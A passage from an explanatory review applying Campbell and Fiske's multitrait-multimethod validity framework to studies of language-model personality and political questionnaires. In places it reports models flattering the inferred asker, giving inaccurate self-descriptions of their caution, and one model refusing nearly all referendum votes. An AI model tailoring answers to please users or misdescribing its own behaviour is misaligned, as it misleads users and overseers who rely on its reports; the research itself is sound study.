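| C3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.58** | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The table contains four kinds of number:

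| Region | Trait | Method | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonals (in brackets) | Same | Same | 0.76 to 0.94 |
| Validity diagonals (in bold) | Same | Different | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod triangles | Different | Same | 0.37 to 0.68 |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles | Different | Different | 0.09 to 0.43 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. All nine of the bold values are at least 0.45.
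2. Each bold value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods. A1 and A2 correlate 0.57. A1 correlates only 0.22 with B2 and 0.11 with C2, while A2 correlates only 0.22 with B1 and 0.09 with C1. Every trait in the example passes.
3. A measure should correlate more strongly with the same trait measured differently than with other traits measured the same way. A1 passes, because its correlations with A2 and A3 (0.57 and 0.56) exceed those with B1 and C1 (0.51 and 0.38). A2 fails, because it correlates 0.68 with B2 but only 0.57 with A1 and 0.67 with A3.
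4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the method. A and B are the most closely related pair in all nine triangles.

The first requirement concerns convergent validity, the agreement between different methods of measuring one construct. The others concern discriminant validity, the evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. All six measures that use method 2 or 3 fail the third requirement, and Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were probably typical of research on differences between people.

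The matrix also shows roughly how much the method contributes to a correlation. A1 and B1, both measured by method 1, correlate at 0.51, while A1 and B2 correlate at only 0.22. The traits are the same in both pairs, so Campbell and Fiske attribute the difference to the shared method. They assume that the tests are about equally reliable, since random error would also lower a correlation.

The remaining 0.22 may reflect a real relation between the traits, something the two methods share, or both. Methods 2 and 3 show such an overlap. Their correlations are higher than those between methods 1 and 2, both for the same trait (an average of 0.64 compared with 0.53) and for different traits (0.36 compared with 0.14). Their same-trait correlations exceed their different-trait correlations by less, 0.27 compared with 0.39, even though they are higher. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske advise judging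 a correlation for one trait by how far it exceeds the correlations around it.

### Reliability and validity on one scale

Methods can be more or less independent, so Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two regions of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Giving someone the same test twice in a row belongs at the reliability end. Comparing two halves of a test is slightly closer to validity, because the items differ, and comparing two dissimilar parts of a test is closer still.

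A correlation of 0.90 between two tests can therefore be strong evidence of validity or merely a sign of reliability, depending on how the researchers obtained the two sets of scores.

### Human measures often fail

In 1934, Kelley and Krey published data on eight character traits in schoolchildren, using ratings by fellow students and a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Campbell and Fiske show the data for the four traits with the most valid measures.

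| Trait | Reliability of peer ratings | Reliability of word test | Peer ratings with word test, same trait | Highest correlation with another trait, both rated by peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The peer ratings were reliable, but they hardly distinguished one virtue from another. Ratings of honesty and school drive correlated at 0.78, almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings. The two methods barely agreed on any trait. Across methods, only school drive correlated more strongly with itself than with the other traits (0.16 versus 0.15).

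Another of their examples is closer to what researchers do with language models. J. B. Carroll collected personality inventory scores, self-ratings and peer ratings on the same five traits. Inventory scores and self-ratings of the same trait correlated 0.52 on average, while peer ratings correlated only 0.33 with the inventory and 0.39 with the self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske consider the 0.52 inflated because both methods rely on people describing themselves. Correlations between different traits were inflated too, averaging 0.27 between the inventory and the self-ratings, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 when peers supplied one of the scores.

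Even in people, good correlations between methods as different as self-ratings and peer ratings are modest, and one of 0.90 would be extraordinary. In one study, 124 first-year clinical psychology students rated themselves on 22 traits, and three teammates who had lived with them for six days also rated them. Assertiveness gave one of the best results, but self-ratings and teammates' ratings of it correlated only 0.46. Self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more, at 0.48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. Campbell and Fiske considered a sample of this study's data typical of the best validity then available for personality ratings.

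### Two questionnaires and 18 models

Serapio-García and colleagues built a matrix for each of 18 models, with the Big Five as traits and two inventories, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, as methods. They chose these inventories because they differ in length and origin. Each model had 1,250 rows of data, one for each combination of 50 biographies and 25 wordings. They found correlations of 0.90 in their best models.

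A model had to pass several tests before the researchers would call its scores valid:

- Alpha, omega and a third reliability coefficient all had to be at least 0.70 on each scale.
- Matching scales, such as extraversion on both inventories, had to correlate at least 0.60.
- That correlation had to exceed the scale's correlations with the other four traits on the other inventory by at least 0.40 on average, ignoring minus signs.
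- The IPIP-NEO scores also had to relate to 11 further scales as they do in people.

The table shows the averages for most of the models, with the range of alpha over the five IPIP-NEO scales.

| Model | Alpha | Same trait, other inventory | Different trait, other inventory | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | -0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | -0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
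| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 0.03 to 0.05 | -0.01 | 0.02 | -0.03 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | -0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | -0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
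| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning had the largest effect on how well the two inventories agreed. In every base model, their scores were practically unrelated. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally showed stronger agreement. In small models, agreement also varied by trait. In Flan-PaLM 8B, the two neuroticism scales correlated above 0.80, but the two openness scales correlated below 0.40.

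GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why convergent validity is not enough. Its scales were reliable and its two inventories correlated 0.84, but different traits correlated 0.55, so it fell well short of the threshold for discriminant validity. The passes for Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini are in some doubt because a summary elsewhere in the paper gives their margins as 0.39 and 0.38, which would both be failures. These match the correlations between different traits in the more detailed results, so they may be copying errors.

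Three of the 11 further scales measured values. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. The researchers counted a scale as valid if its correlations matched or exceeded those in people. This criterion is more lenient than that of Campbell and Fiske (1959), who warn that a test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else.

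### The exploratory factor analysis

Serapio-García and colleagues did not treat factor analysis as a test of validity, and gave three reasons. First, they were using existing questionnaires, whose scales were already fixed. Second, they scored each trait as the average of its items, and saw no need to check the factors as long as these averages passed the other tests. Third, their rows of data reused the same biographies with different instructions, so they lacked the random variation between individuals that factor analysis needs.

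The last reason is a good one, but it also counts against the matrix, because factor analysis starts from correlations between answers, and the correlations in the matrix come from the same repeated biographies. Some biographies are also nearly the same. Two describe a widow who wants to travel the world as a famous photographer, and two describe an East Asian man called Tom whose favourite food is pizza.

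The researchers still ran an exploratory analysis on the 13 models with suitable data. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 per cent of the IPIP-NEO items loaded at least 0.30 on the expected factor. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45 per cent did, although the model's margin of 0.40 had just met the threshold for discriminant validity. Scores based on the factors also agreed unevenly with the ordinary scores, correlating 0.90 for openness in GPT-4o but only 0.41 for extraversion. So a model's average scores can meet the validity threshold even if many items do not load on the factors they do in people.

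### How different were the two methods?

The best models clearly meet the first two of Campbell and Fiske's requirements. The third compares the agreement between methods with the correlations between traits on a single inventory. Serapio-García and colleagues' rule for discriminant validity doesn't test this, because it uses only correlations between the two inventories. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a score comes from the method, as Campbell and Fiske could by comparing 0.51 with 0.22.

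The more serious problem is that the two methods are so similar. Both ask for self-ratings on a five-point scale, and some of their items are nearly identical, such as "Worry about things" in the IPIP-NEO and "Worries a lot" in the BFI. For each row, the researchers also used the same biography, the same introductory phrase and an equivalent wording of the answer scale. In Carroll's data, two forms of self-description agreed better with each other than either did with peer ratings, even though those people weren't given a biography to answer from. This comparison is therefore near the reliability end of the continuum from reliability to validity. The 11 other scales don't help much, because they are also questionnaires and the model answers them with the same biographies.

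Many of the biographies reveal something about personality. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out, and a third says that people notice how organised they are. A model that only infers what each person is like can have a high alpha without any traits of its own. Its answers to both inventories would reflect the same inference, so matching scales would correlate highly. Different traits would correlate only as far as the biographies or the model's assumptions about people link them, and the pattern would be the same on both inventories. The matrix could therefore meet all four requirements.

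A bias that affects every trait, such as a preference for flattering answers, also raises the correlations between different traits, so Campbell and Fiske's comparisons offer some protection against it. They offer no protection against a shared source of information about each separate trait, such as a biography.

The base models received the same biographies and items, but their inventories did not agree, so the prompts don't produce agreement automatically. A model has to understand the description, apply it to hundreds of separate statements and keep the five traits at least partly distinct. The models answered each item in a fresh conversation, so they could not copy their earlier answers. But a base model may fail simply because it does not follow the instruction to answer as someone else, so this evidence supports a claim about how well models portray people.

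Two further analyses would show where the agreement comes from, and neither requires new answers:

- The researchers could pair a persona's BFI score under one wording with its IPIP-NEO score under another. Any agreement that came from the shared wording would disappear.
- They could pair one model's BFI scores with another model's IPIP-NEO scores for the same personas. If the correlation stayed near 0.90, it would come from the biographies and from knowledge that both models have. If it fell sharply, each model would be adding something consistent of its own, though this could still be a response style.

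To address the problem of shared methods, the researchers had the largest model of each family write social media posts, and used software to rate the personality expressed in them. These ratings correlated 0.67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in people. However, the prompts for both tasks contained the same trait adjectives, such as "energetic" and "talkative", at the same intensity. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the models followed one instruction in two tasks. A better test would compare personas instructed to have the same level of a trait, and check whether those with higher questionnaire scores also wrote posts that expressed more of it.

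Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality they measure "synthetic" throughout, and say that their method quantifies traits that people may perceive in a model's outputs. Their evidence fits this claim. It indicates that large instruction-tuned models can portray a described person consistently across two questionnaires, and that the portrayed traits relate to each other and to emotions, aggression and values much as they do in people. In places the researchers claim more, for example that the scores capture "latent LLM personality levels". Their design can't support this because, although they compared average scores between models, they tested validity only across personas within each model and never measured a model without a persona.

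The procedure may be more useful than these results. In the announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes it as a framework for validating an AI evaluation and testing how well that evaluation predicts real behaviour. Other researchers could keep the procedure and replace one of the questionnaires with a more independent method.

### Newer models and more varied methods

The newest of the 18 models is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, several generations behind the models in use at the end of 2026. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a replication, with four newer open models, including GLM-5.1 and Gemma 4, and more varied methods.

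They gave each model personas of two kinds. Seventy-five were fictional characters or public figures, and 200 were ordinary chatbot users, each known only from a single conversation in one of two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. The researchers then measured six narrow traits, among them assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination, in three ways:

- The persona rated itself on 18 items based on the BFI-2.
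- It chose what it would do in 30 everyday situations. Each option had a fixed score, so no judge was necessary.
- It answered 18 open questions about its concrete behaviour, and an LLM judge, a language model used to rate the outputs of a model, scored the answers.

| | Characters and public figures | WildChat users | LMSYS users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings with choices in situations | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
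| Self-ratings with judged open answers | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Campbell and Fiske's comparisons passed | 68% | 75% | 63% |

Agreement between methods was again much higher than is usual in people. But between a quarter and over a third of the comparisons failed, meaning that different traits correlated at least as strongly as one trait measured in two ways. Some failures are expected, because two of the six traits, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination, belong to openness.

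For the characters and public figures, the researchers also compared the models' answers with an online community's votes on each one's personality. When the persona prompt contained only quotations from the person, the two behavioural measures correlated 0.65 to 0.78 with the model's self-ratings, depending on the model, but only 0.47 to 0.55 with the votes. Zhang and colleagues note that the correlations with the votes could be lower because the votes are a rough measure, but using one model for every method also inflates the correlations with the self-ratings, and they cannot separate the two effects. They describe their results as a test of internal consistency, and recommend taking the self-ratings from a different model so that they don't share a source with the behavioural measures.

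*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) compared simulated people's scores on a HEXACO questionnaire with scores based on their ratings of adjectives. Because the same underlying model gave both sets of answers, the researchers similarly took the agreement as a sign of internal consistency in the simulated profiles.

None of these matrices shows whether models differ in a trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes one that could, because its correlations are calculated across models. It correlates scores on a new questionnaire for AI with scores on the BFI. The new scales measure different traits from the Big Five, so the matrix has no true validity diagonal, only pairs that should be related in theory, such as boldness and openness. Both methods are again questionnaires. The estimates are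 also imprecise, because with 25 models an observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.75.

### Ranking the methods by independence

Campbell and Fiske recommend choosing methods that give no reason to expect shared method variance. If this is impossible, the researcher should vary the source of the data, the situation, the role of the observers and the scoring as much as possible. For a language model, this advice gives roughly the following order of methods, from least to most independent of a self-rating questionnaire.

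| Second method | What it still shares with the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| The same questionnaire in a new order or wording | Almost everything, so agreement is evidence of reliability |
| Another self-rating questionnaire | Self-description, the rating scale and often the meaning of the items |
| Forced choice between equally flattering statements | Self-description and the meaning of the items |
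| Choices in described situations, with a fixed score for each option | The model's account of what it would do, and options whose purpose it may recognise |
| Behaviour in a task, rated by an LLM judge | Possible biases that the judge and the model have in common |
| Behaviour in a task, rated by people or scored by a fixed rule | Only the model and whatever the prompts have in common |

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this order. For the characters and public figures, self-ratings correlated 0.80 with choices in situations, 0.71 with open-ended answers scored by an LLM judge, and 0.62 with the community's votes. Noise in the judge's scores and the votes probably explains part of the decline, and the votes are about the character rather than the model's behaviour.

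Whether an LLM judge counts as an independent method depends on which judge the researcher uses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* relied mainly on human raters because LLM judges may share biases with the models they rate. It also barred LLM judges from rating models made by their own developer.

The order applies only if the prompt does not supply the trait. If a persona prompt calls the model talkative, it affects both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, so the two will agree even when humans rate the behaviour. To test whether models differ in agreeableness, a researcher should therefore leave out personas, give many models a questionnaire, and have people rate the models' behaviour in tasks without seeing the questionnaire scores. Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly different methods sufficient for convergent validity.

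Discriminant validity has no such minimum. They recommend including at least two traits that should be unrelated in theory, but a matrix can only show that a measure is distinct from measures of the other traits in it. A measure of social poise, for example, is probably easy to distinguish from a measure of interest in art, but it should also be distinct from a measure of leadership.

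## Comparing questionnaire scores with what the model does

A more independent check on a questionnaire is to compare its scores with the model's behaviour. A model that scores high on caution should hesitate over more requests than one that scores low. Criterion validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome outside the questionnaire that the score should, in theory, predict. Most studies have found it to be low for language models. But behaviour is also hard to measure, and some of these low correlations are no lower than those found in people.

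### How to measure behaviour

The most thorough example is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, in which Juan Manuel Contreras tested models from 17 developers. The first step is to find prompts that invite the behaviour without requiring it. If the trait is wordiness, a request for a long essay would measure whether a model follows instructions, and a request for the capital of France would leave little room for a long answer. Contreras used 20 prompts in the casual tone of ordinary users, four for each of five traits. In one prompt for boldness, the user asks for restaurant recommendations, and the model can answer with a firm favourite or a neutral list.

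Each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, which produced 2,500 responses. Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but reducing the influence of any one prompt's peculiarities requires more prompts.

Contreras then scored the responses in three ways:

- Human raters. In all, 151 people rated 300 of the responses, nearly all of which received at least two ratings. They read the exchange and said how far they agreed with five statements about it, one per trait. A random choice decided whether each statement was forward-keyed or reverse-keyed, because raters can also have a habit of agreeing.
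- LLM judges. Between them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored every response on the same statements, after seeing four worked examples. None of them rated its own developer's models, because judges tend to favour text like their own.
- Counts taken from the text, such as the number of words, disclaimers or offers of further help.

Counting words or phrases involves no judgement, but the counts may not measure the intended trait. Word count correlated 0.44 with people's ratings of verbosity, which is reasonable. Counts of refusal phrases correlated -0.42 with their ratings of guardedness, so Contreras did not interpret them. The prompts invited degrees of caution rather than outright refusals, and the phrase list apparently picked up polite deflections.

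The two kinds of rater differed in reliability:

| Trait | Agreement between people on a response | Agreement between LLM judges on a response | Reliability of a model's average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The first two columns are intraclass correlations. The last column matters most here because the study compares models, not single responses. To estimate its values, Contreras repeatedly split each model's human ratings (typically 37) into random halves and correlated the halves across models.

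LLM judges agreed with each other more than people did, but that does not make them more accurate. Their verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, twice the correlation for people's ratings, so the judges were mostly measuring length.

### A questionnaire about what models do

When Big Five scores fail to predict a model's behaviour, it may be because the Big Five are the wrong traits for models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about behaviours known to differ between models, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." In 240 of them, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four responses to choose from. Every model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

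A factor analysis of the 240 statements kept 100 of them, on five factors:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement)
- guardedness (caution and refusal when a request is ambiguous)
- boldness (original and opinionated answers)
- verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers to continue).

The scales had alphas of at least 0.93, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at least 0.965 with scores from the other 15. The models therefore described themselves very consistently. The correlations across the 25 models show how far the descriptions matched their behaviour:

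| Trait | Self-report with people's ratings | Self-report with LLM judges | People with LLM judges | Self-report with people, corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | -0.18 |
| Guardedness | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 | -0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
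| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and LLM judges agreed at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways observers could see. Self-reports hardly reflected those differences, correlating with human ratings at 0.09 on average (95 per cent confidence interval -0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average for guardedness.

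Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 per cent of the highest value that the noisy ratings would allow. The interval is wide, from -0.18 to 0.70, but a separate analysis of each prompt also found a positive relation. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), but it predicted how many times the model offered further help somewhat better (0.35), so it may be related more to unrequested extras than to length.

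One possible explanation is that verbosity is easy to observe and neither clearly good nor clearly bad. People's self-ratings also agree best with other people's ratings on traits of this kind. But raters agreed even more closely on guardedness, which suggests it was easier to observe, and self-reports did not predict it. Contreras suggests that developers may train models to present themselves as careful, regardless of how careful they actually are. An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected an error that had left some items scored in the opposite direction from the rest of their scale.

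The two item formats also gave nearly unrelated scores. Contreras planned the items around 12 topics, and each of the 25 models has two scores per topic, one from its ratings of statements and one from its choices in described situations. Across models, the two scores correlated -0.07 on average. This suggests that models' self-reports are inconsistent with each other as well as with their behavior. The evidence is not conclusive, because each topic had only five situations. Some topic scores also may not have measured a single attribute, since the factor analysis had regrouped the statements into five traits that cut across the 12 topics.

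### When self-report agrees with LLM judges

The responsiveness scale correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a researcher who used only LLM judges would have concluded that the scale works.

Contreras tested whether a single factor, such as real responsiveness, could explain all three measures. Suppose self-report loads *a* on the factor, the judges' ratings load *b* and people's ratings load *c*, and none of the loadings is negative. The correlations should then be

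- *ab* between self-report and judges,
- *bc* between judges and people,
- *ac* between self-report and people.

Multiplying the first two correlations gives *ab* × *bc* = *b*² × *ac*. Because *b*² cannot exceed 1, the product cannot exceed *ac*. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.32 when calculated from unrounded values, but the observed value was 0.18. Random error in people's ratings does not explain the shortfall, because it reduces *c*, which lowers both *ac* and the product by the same proportion.

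The shortfall of 0.14 could still be due to chance, because its 95 per cent interval runs from a shortfall of 0.36 to an excess of 0.07. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of models, so excluding zero would take about 60 independent models if the shortfall stayed the same. Contreras used 25, several of which came from the same developers.

The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but would not have been after correcting for testing five traits. The comparison also favours the judges, because they rated all 100 of a model's responses, while people rated about 12. Correcting for unreliability raises the figure for people from 0.18 to 0.26, which accounts for less than half of the gap.

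If the gap is real, the likely cause is shared method variance: self-reports and judges' ratings agree because of how language models work, not because of the trait. Developers train their models towards similar ideas of a helpful assistant. A model closer to that ideal may describe itself as responsive and also write in a style that another model recognises as responsive, even if people don't find it so. The usual precautions of using several judges, checking that they agree and not letting them rate their own developer's models would not remove a bias that every judge shares. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67, so any shared bias would have to involve subtler features of the writing.

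The LLM judges could also be right. Human raters agreed poorly about how responsive a single answer was, and they saw far fewer answers than the judges did. If so, the self-reports are partly accurate, but the human ratings were too noisy to show it. More human ratings of the same responses would help decide between the two explanations. Until then, agreement between a model's self-report and an LLM judge is weak evidence that either reflects what users experience.

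### Which answers a model is likely to give

Song and colleagues did not use raters. They used a dataset of 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible answers. For that dataset, 681 people had already filled out questionnaires and said how similar each answer was to their own thinking. An answer counts as agreeable, for example, if the people who identified with it tended to score high on agreeableness. The researchers then calculated how probable each answer was for eight open models. A model scores high on agreeableness if it gives higher probabilities to the agreeable answers.

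This gave each model a ranking of the Big Five traits and a ranking of ten values, such as power and benevolence, to compare with its questionnaire rankings.

| Rankings compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Answer probabilities with long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Answer probabilities with short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

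The questionnaires agreed with each other far better than with the answer probabilities. For single models, the correlations on the Big Five ranged from -0.80 to 0.90, but with only five traits to rank, a range this wide can easily arise by chance. The averages are more informative, and the difference between the first row and the others was statistically significant.

The models answered less consistently when items were rewritten to hide their purpose. The rewriting also brought questionnaire scores slightly closer to the answer probabilities, on both values and the Big Five. If the new items were simply worse, they should have had the opposite effect. This supports the researchers' view that models answer the original items consistently partly because they recognise what the items measure.

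Persona prompts affected the two measures differently. When seven of the models answered as, for example, an older or a right-wing person, their scores on the longer values questionnaire shifted in much the same way as real groups differ in the European Social Survey. The average similarity to those real differences was 0.60 for questionnaire scores and -0.03 for answer probabilities, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of differences and 0 means no relation.

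It is debatable whether these probabilities count as behaviour, since the models did not write the answers. The answers were at least plausible, because when the researchers had each model write ten of its own, the most probable of the five fixed answers typically ranked fourth among the 15. The dataset is also a weak measure of values. The intended value explained about 8 per cent of the variance in people's ratings of the answers, compared with 2 per cent by chance, but 53 per cent of the variance in models' questionnaire answers. The lack of grouping by value in the models' probabilities is therefore less striking than the contrast with the questionnaires suggests.

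### Designed personalities in conversation

A chatbot developer may want to know whether a personality written into the prompt comes across to users. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, created 500 chatbots from GPT-4o by combining 100 personality descriptions with five tasks, from job interviews to travel planning. Each description used five adjectives, such as "extremely kind", meant to make one Big Five personality trait very high or very low. The chatbots filled out three questionnaires. Then 500 people each did a task with one chatbot and rated its personality.

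The three questionnaires correlated about 0.85 with each other. Their correlation with users' ratings averaged 0.58 for agreeableness, but only 0.33 for neuroticism, 0.24 for conscientiousness, 0.23 for openness and 0.20 for extraversion. Because only one person rated each chatbot, rating errors must have lowered these figures. But each chatbot's prompt described its personality during both the questionnaire and the conversation, which should have made agreement between scores and ratings easier than it is for people.

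Much depended on whether the task gave the trait a chance to show. For extraversion:

| Task | Users' ratings, high setting | Users' ratings, low setting | Self-report with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 4.37 | 2.93 | 0.40 |
| Travel planning | 4.10 | 2.93 | 0.28 |
| Social support | 3.93 | 3.50 | 0.03 |
| Job interview | 3.70 | 3.40 | 0.19 |
| Guided learning | 3.90 | 3.60 | 0.05 |

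The questionnaires predicted users' ratings better in the two tasks where users could easily tell an extraverted chatbot from an introverted one than in the other three, where there was little difference in the ratings to predict.

Zou and colleagues also found that chatbots' self-reports hardly predicted how highly users rated the interaction, with correlations between -0.17 and 0.17. Users' ratings of the chatbot's personality predicted this much better, with correlations up to 0.76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. This comparison favors the users' ratings, because the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and the interaction, so a good general impression would have raised both scores.

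Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured behaviour with tasks from psychology instead. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-control, and then measured:

- risk-taking, by how many of 32 cards the model turned over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them
- stereotyping, by whether it paired the names of social groups with good or bad words
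- honesty, by whether its stated confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it stuck to that confidence when asked again
- sycophancy, by whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

Research on people predicts the direction of many of the links between trait scores and behaviour on tasks, for example that extraverts take more risks. About 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the predicted direction, where guessing would give 50. Larger models did better when all links were counted, significant or not: 82 per cent ran in the predicted direction in Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance, 68 per cent in GPT-4o and 64 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

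These figures are weak evidence against traits, however, because the researchers calculated them within each model, from 27 runs that differed only in system prompt, temperature and chance. Even a model with a perfectly stable trait would show no meaningful link between self-reports and behavior across such runs. The persona experiment is more convincing because the personas changed the self-reports. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no effect on sycophancy, and telling them to be self-controlled hardly affected their risk-taking.

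Han and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that personas change what models say about themselves more than what they do. In the study by Zou and colleagues, users rated chatbots given agreeable descriptions between 3.27 and 4.50 for agreeableness, depending on the task, and those given disagreeable ones between 1.43 and 2.07. Personas can therefore change how a model treats people in conversation. Whether a model gives in on a moral dilemma is a narrower question, and even a warm, friendly person may not give in.

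### Political questionnaires

Researchers have most often compared questionnaire answers with other kinds of answer when studying political attitudes. They often use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models had used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, none of the ten models they tested answered every proposition, and several GPT models answered none. In a sample of the unusable responses, 95 per cent stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

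They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. GPT-4 classified the free-text answers and matched human labels in at least 99 per cent of the cases checked, so classification errors can't explain the changes. Neither model changed in the other direction on any proposition, so a response style that depends on the format seems a likely cause. The changes mostly made the models appear more right-wing on economic questions and more libertarian on social ones.

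These models date from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues thought later ones might be more stable. Rewording also affected the free-text answers, so they recommended making claims about specific uses of a model rather than its politics in general. *IssueBench* (2025) applied this advice to writing assistance. It combines 3,916 templates from real user requests with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to give 2.49 million prompts. Realistic prompts have method variance too. According to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), the words needed to make a template grammatical with every issue and stance are rarely neutral, and they shift the estimates of a model's position.

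The main argument for the forced-choice test is that it makes large comparisons practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) needed millions of answers, which would have been too expensive to collect as free text. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different political tests. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) accepts such tests but warns against using a single pass. It reports that letting a model write an intermediate answer first can change its position. It also reports that political personas affect performance on sensitive classification tasks, though a persona's position on the political compass does not straightforwardly predict the effect.

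Political tests that agree with each other may still fail to predict a model's decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire from the 2023 Swiss election and asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums. One of the nine refused almost every vote. On the questionnaire, the other eight agreed most with left-wing parties and generally agreed less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, most of them were closest to centrist parties. Grok voted yes on only 6 per cent of the proposals and Mistral on 17 per cent, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative, which looks more like a bias against change than a political position.

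Barmettler also found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums (a correlation of -0.25). With only eight models, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about -0.8 to 0.55. The shift towards the centre is firmer evidence, since it occurred in all eight. Even so, some of the models' answers may reflect referendum results in their training data. The prompt included each vote's title and date, and GPT-5.4's answers matched the actual result 98 per cent of the time. A model that reproduces the results will look centrist if the centre parties are usually on the winning side.

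Political scores also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent. When the prompt said the person asking was a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When it said the person was a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

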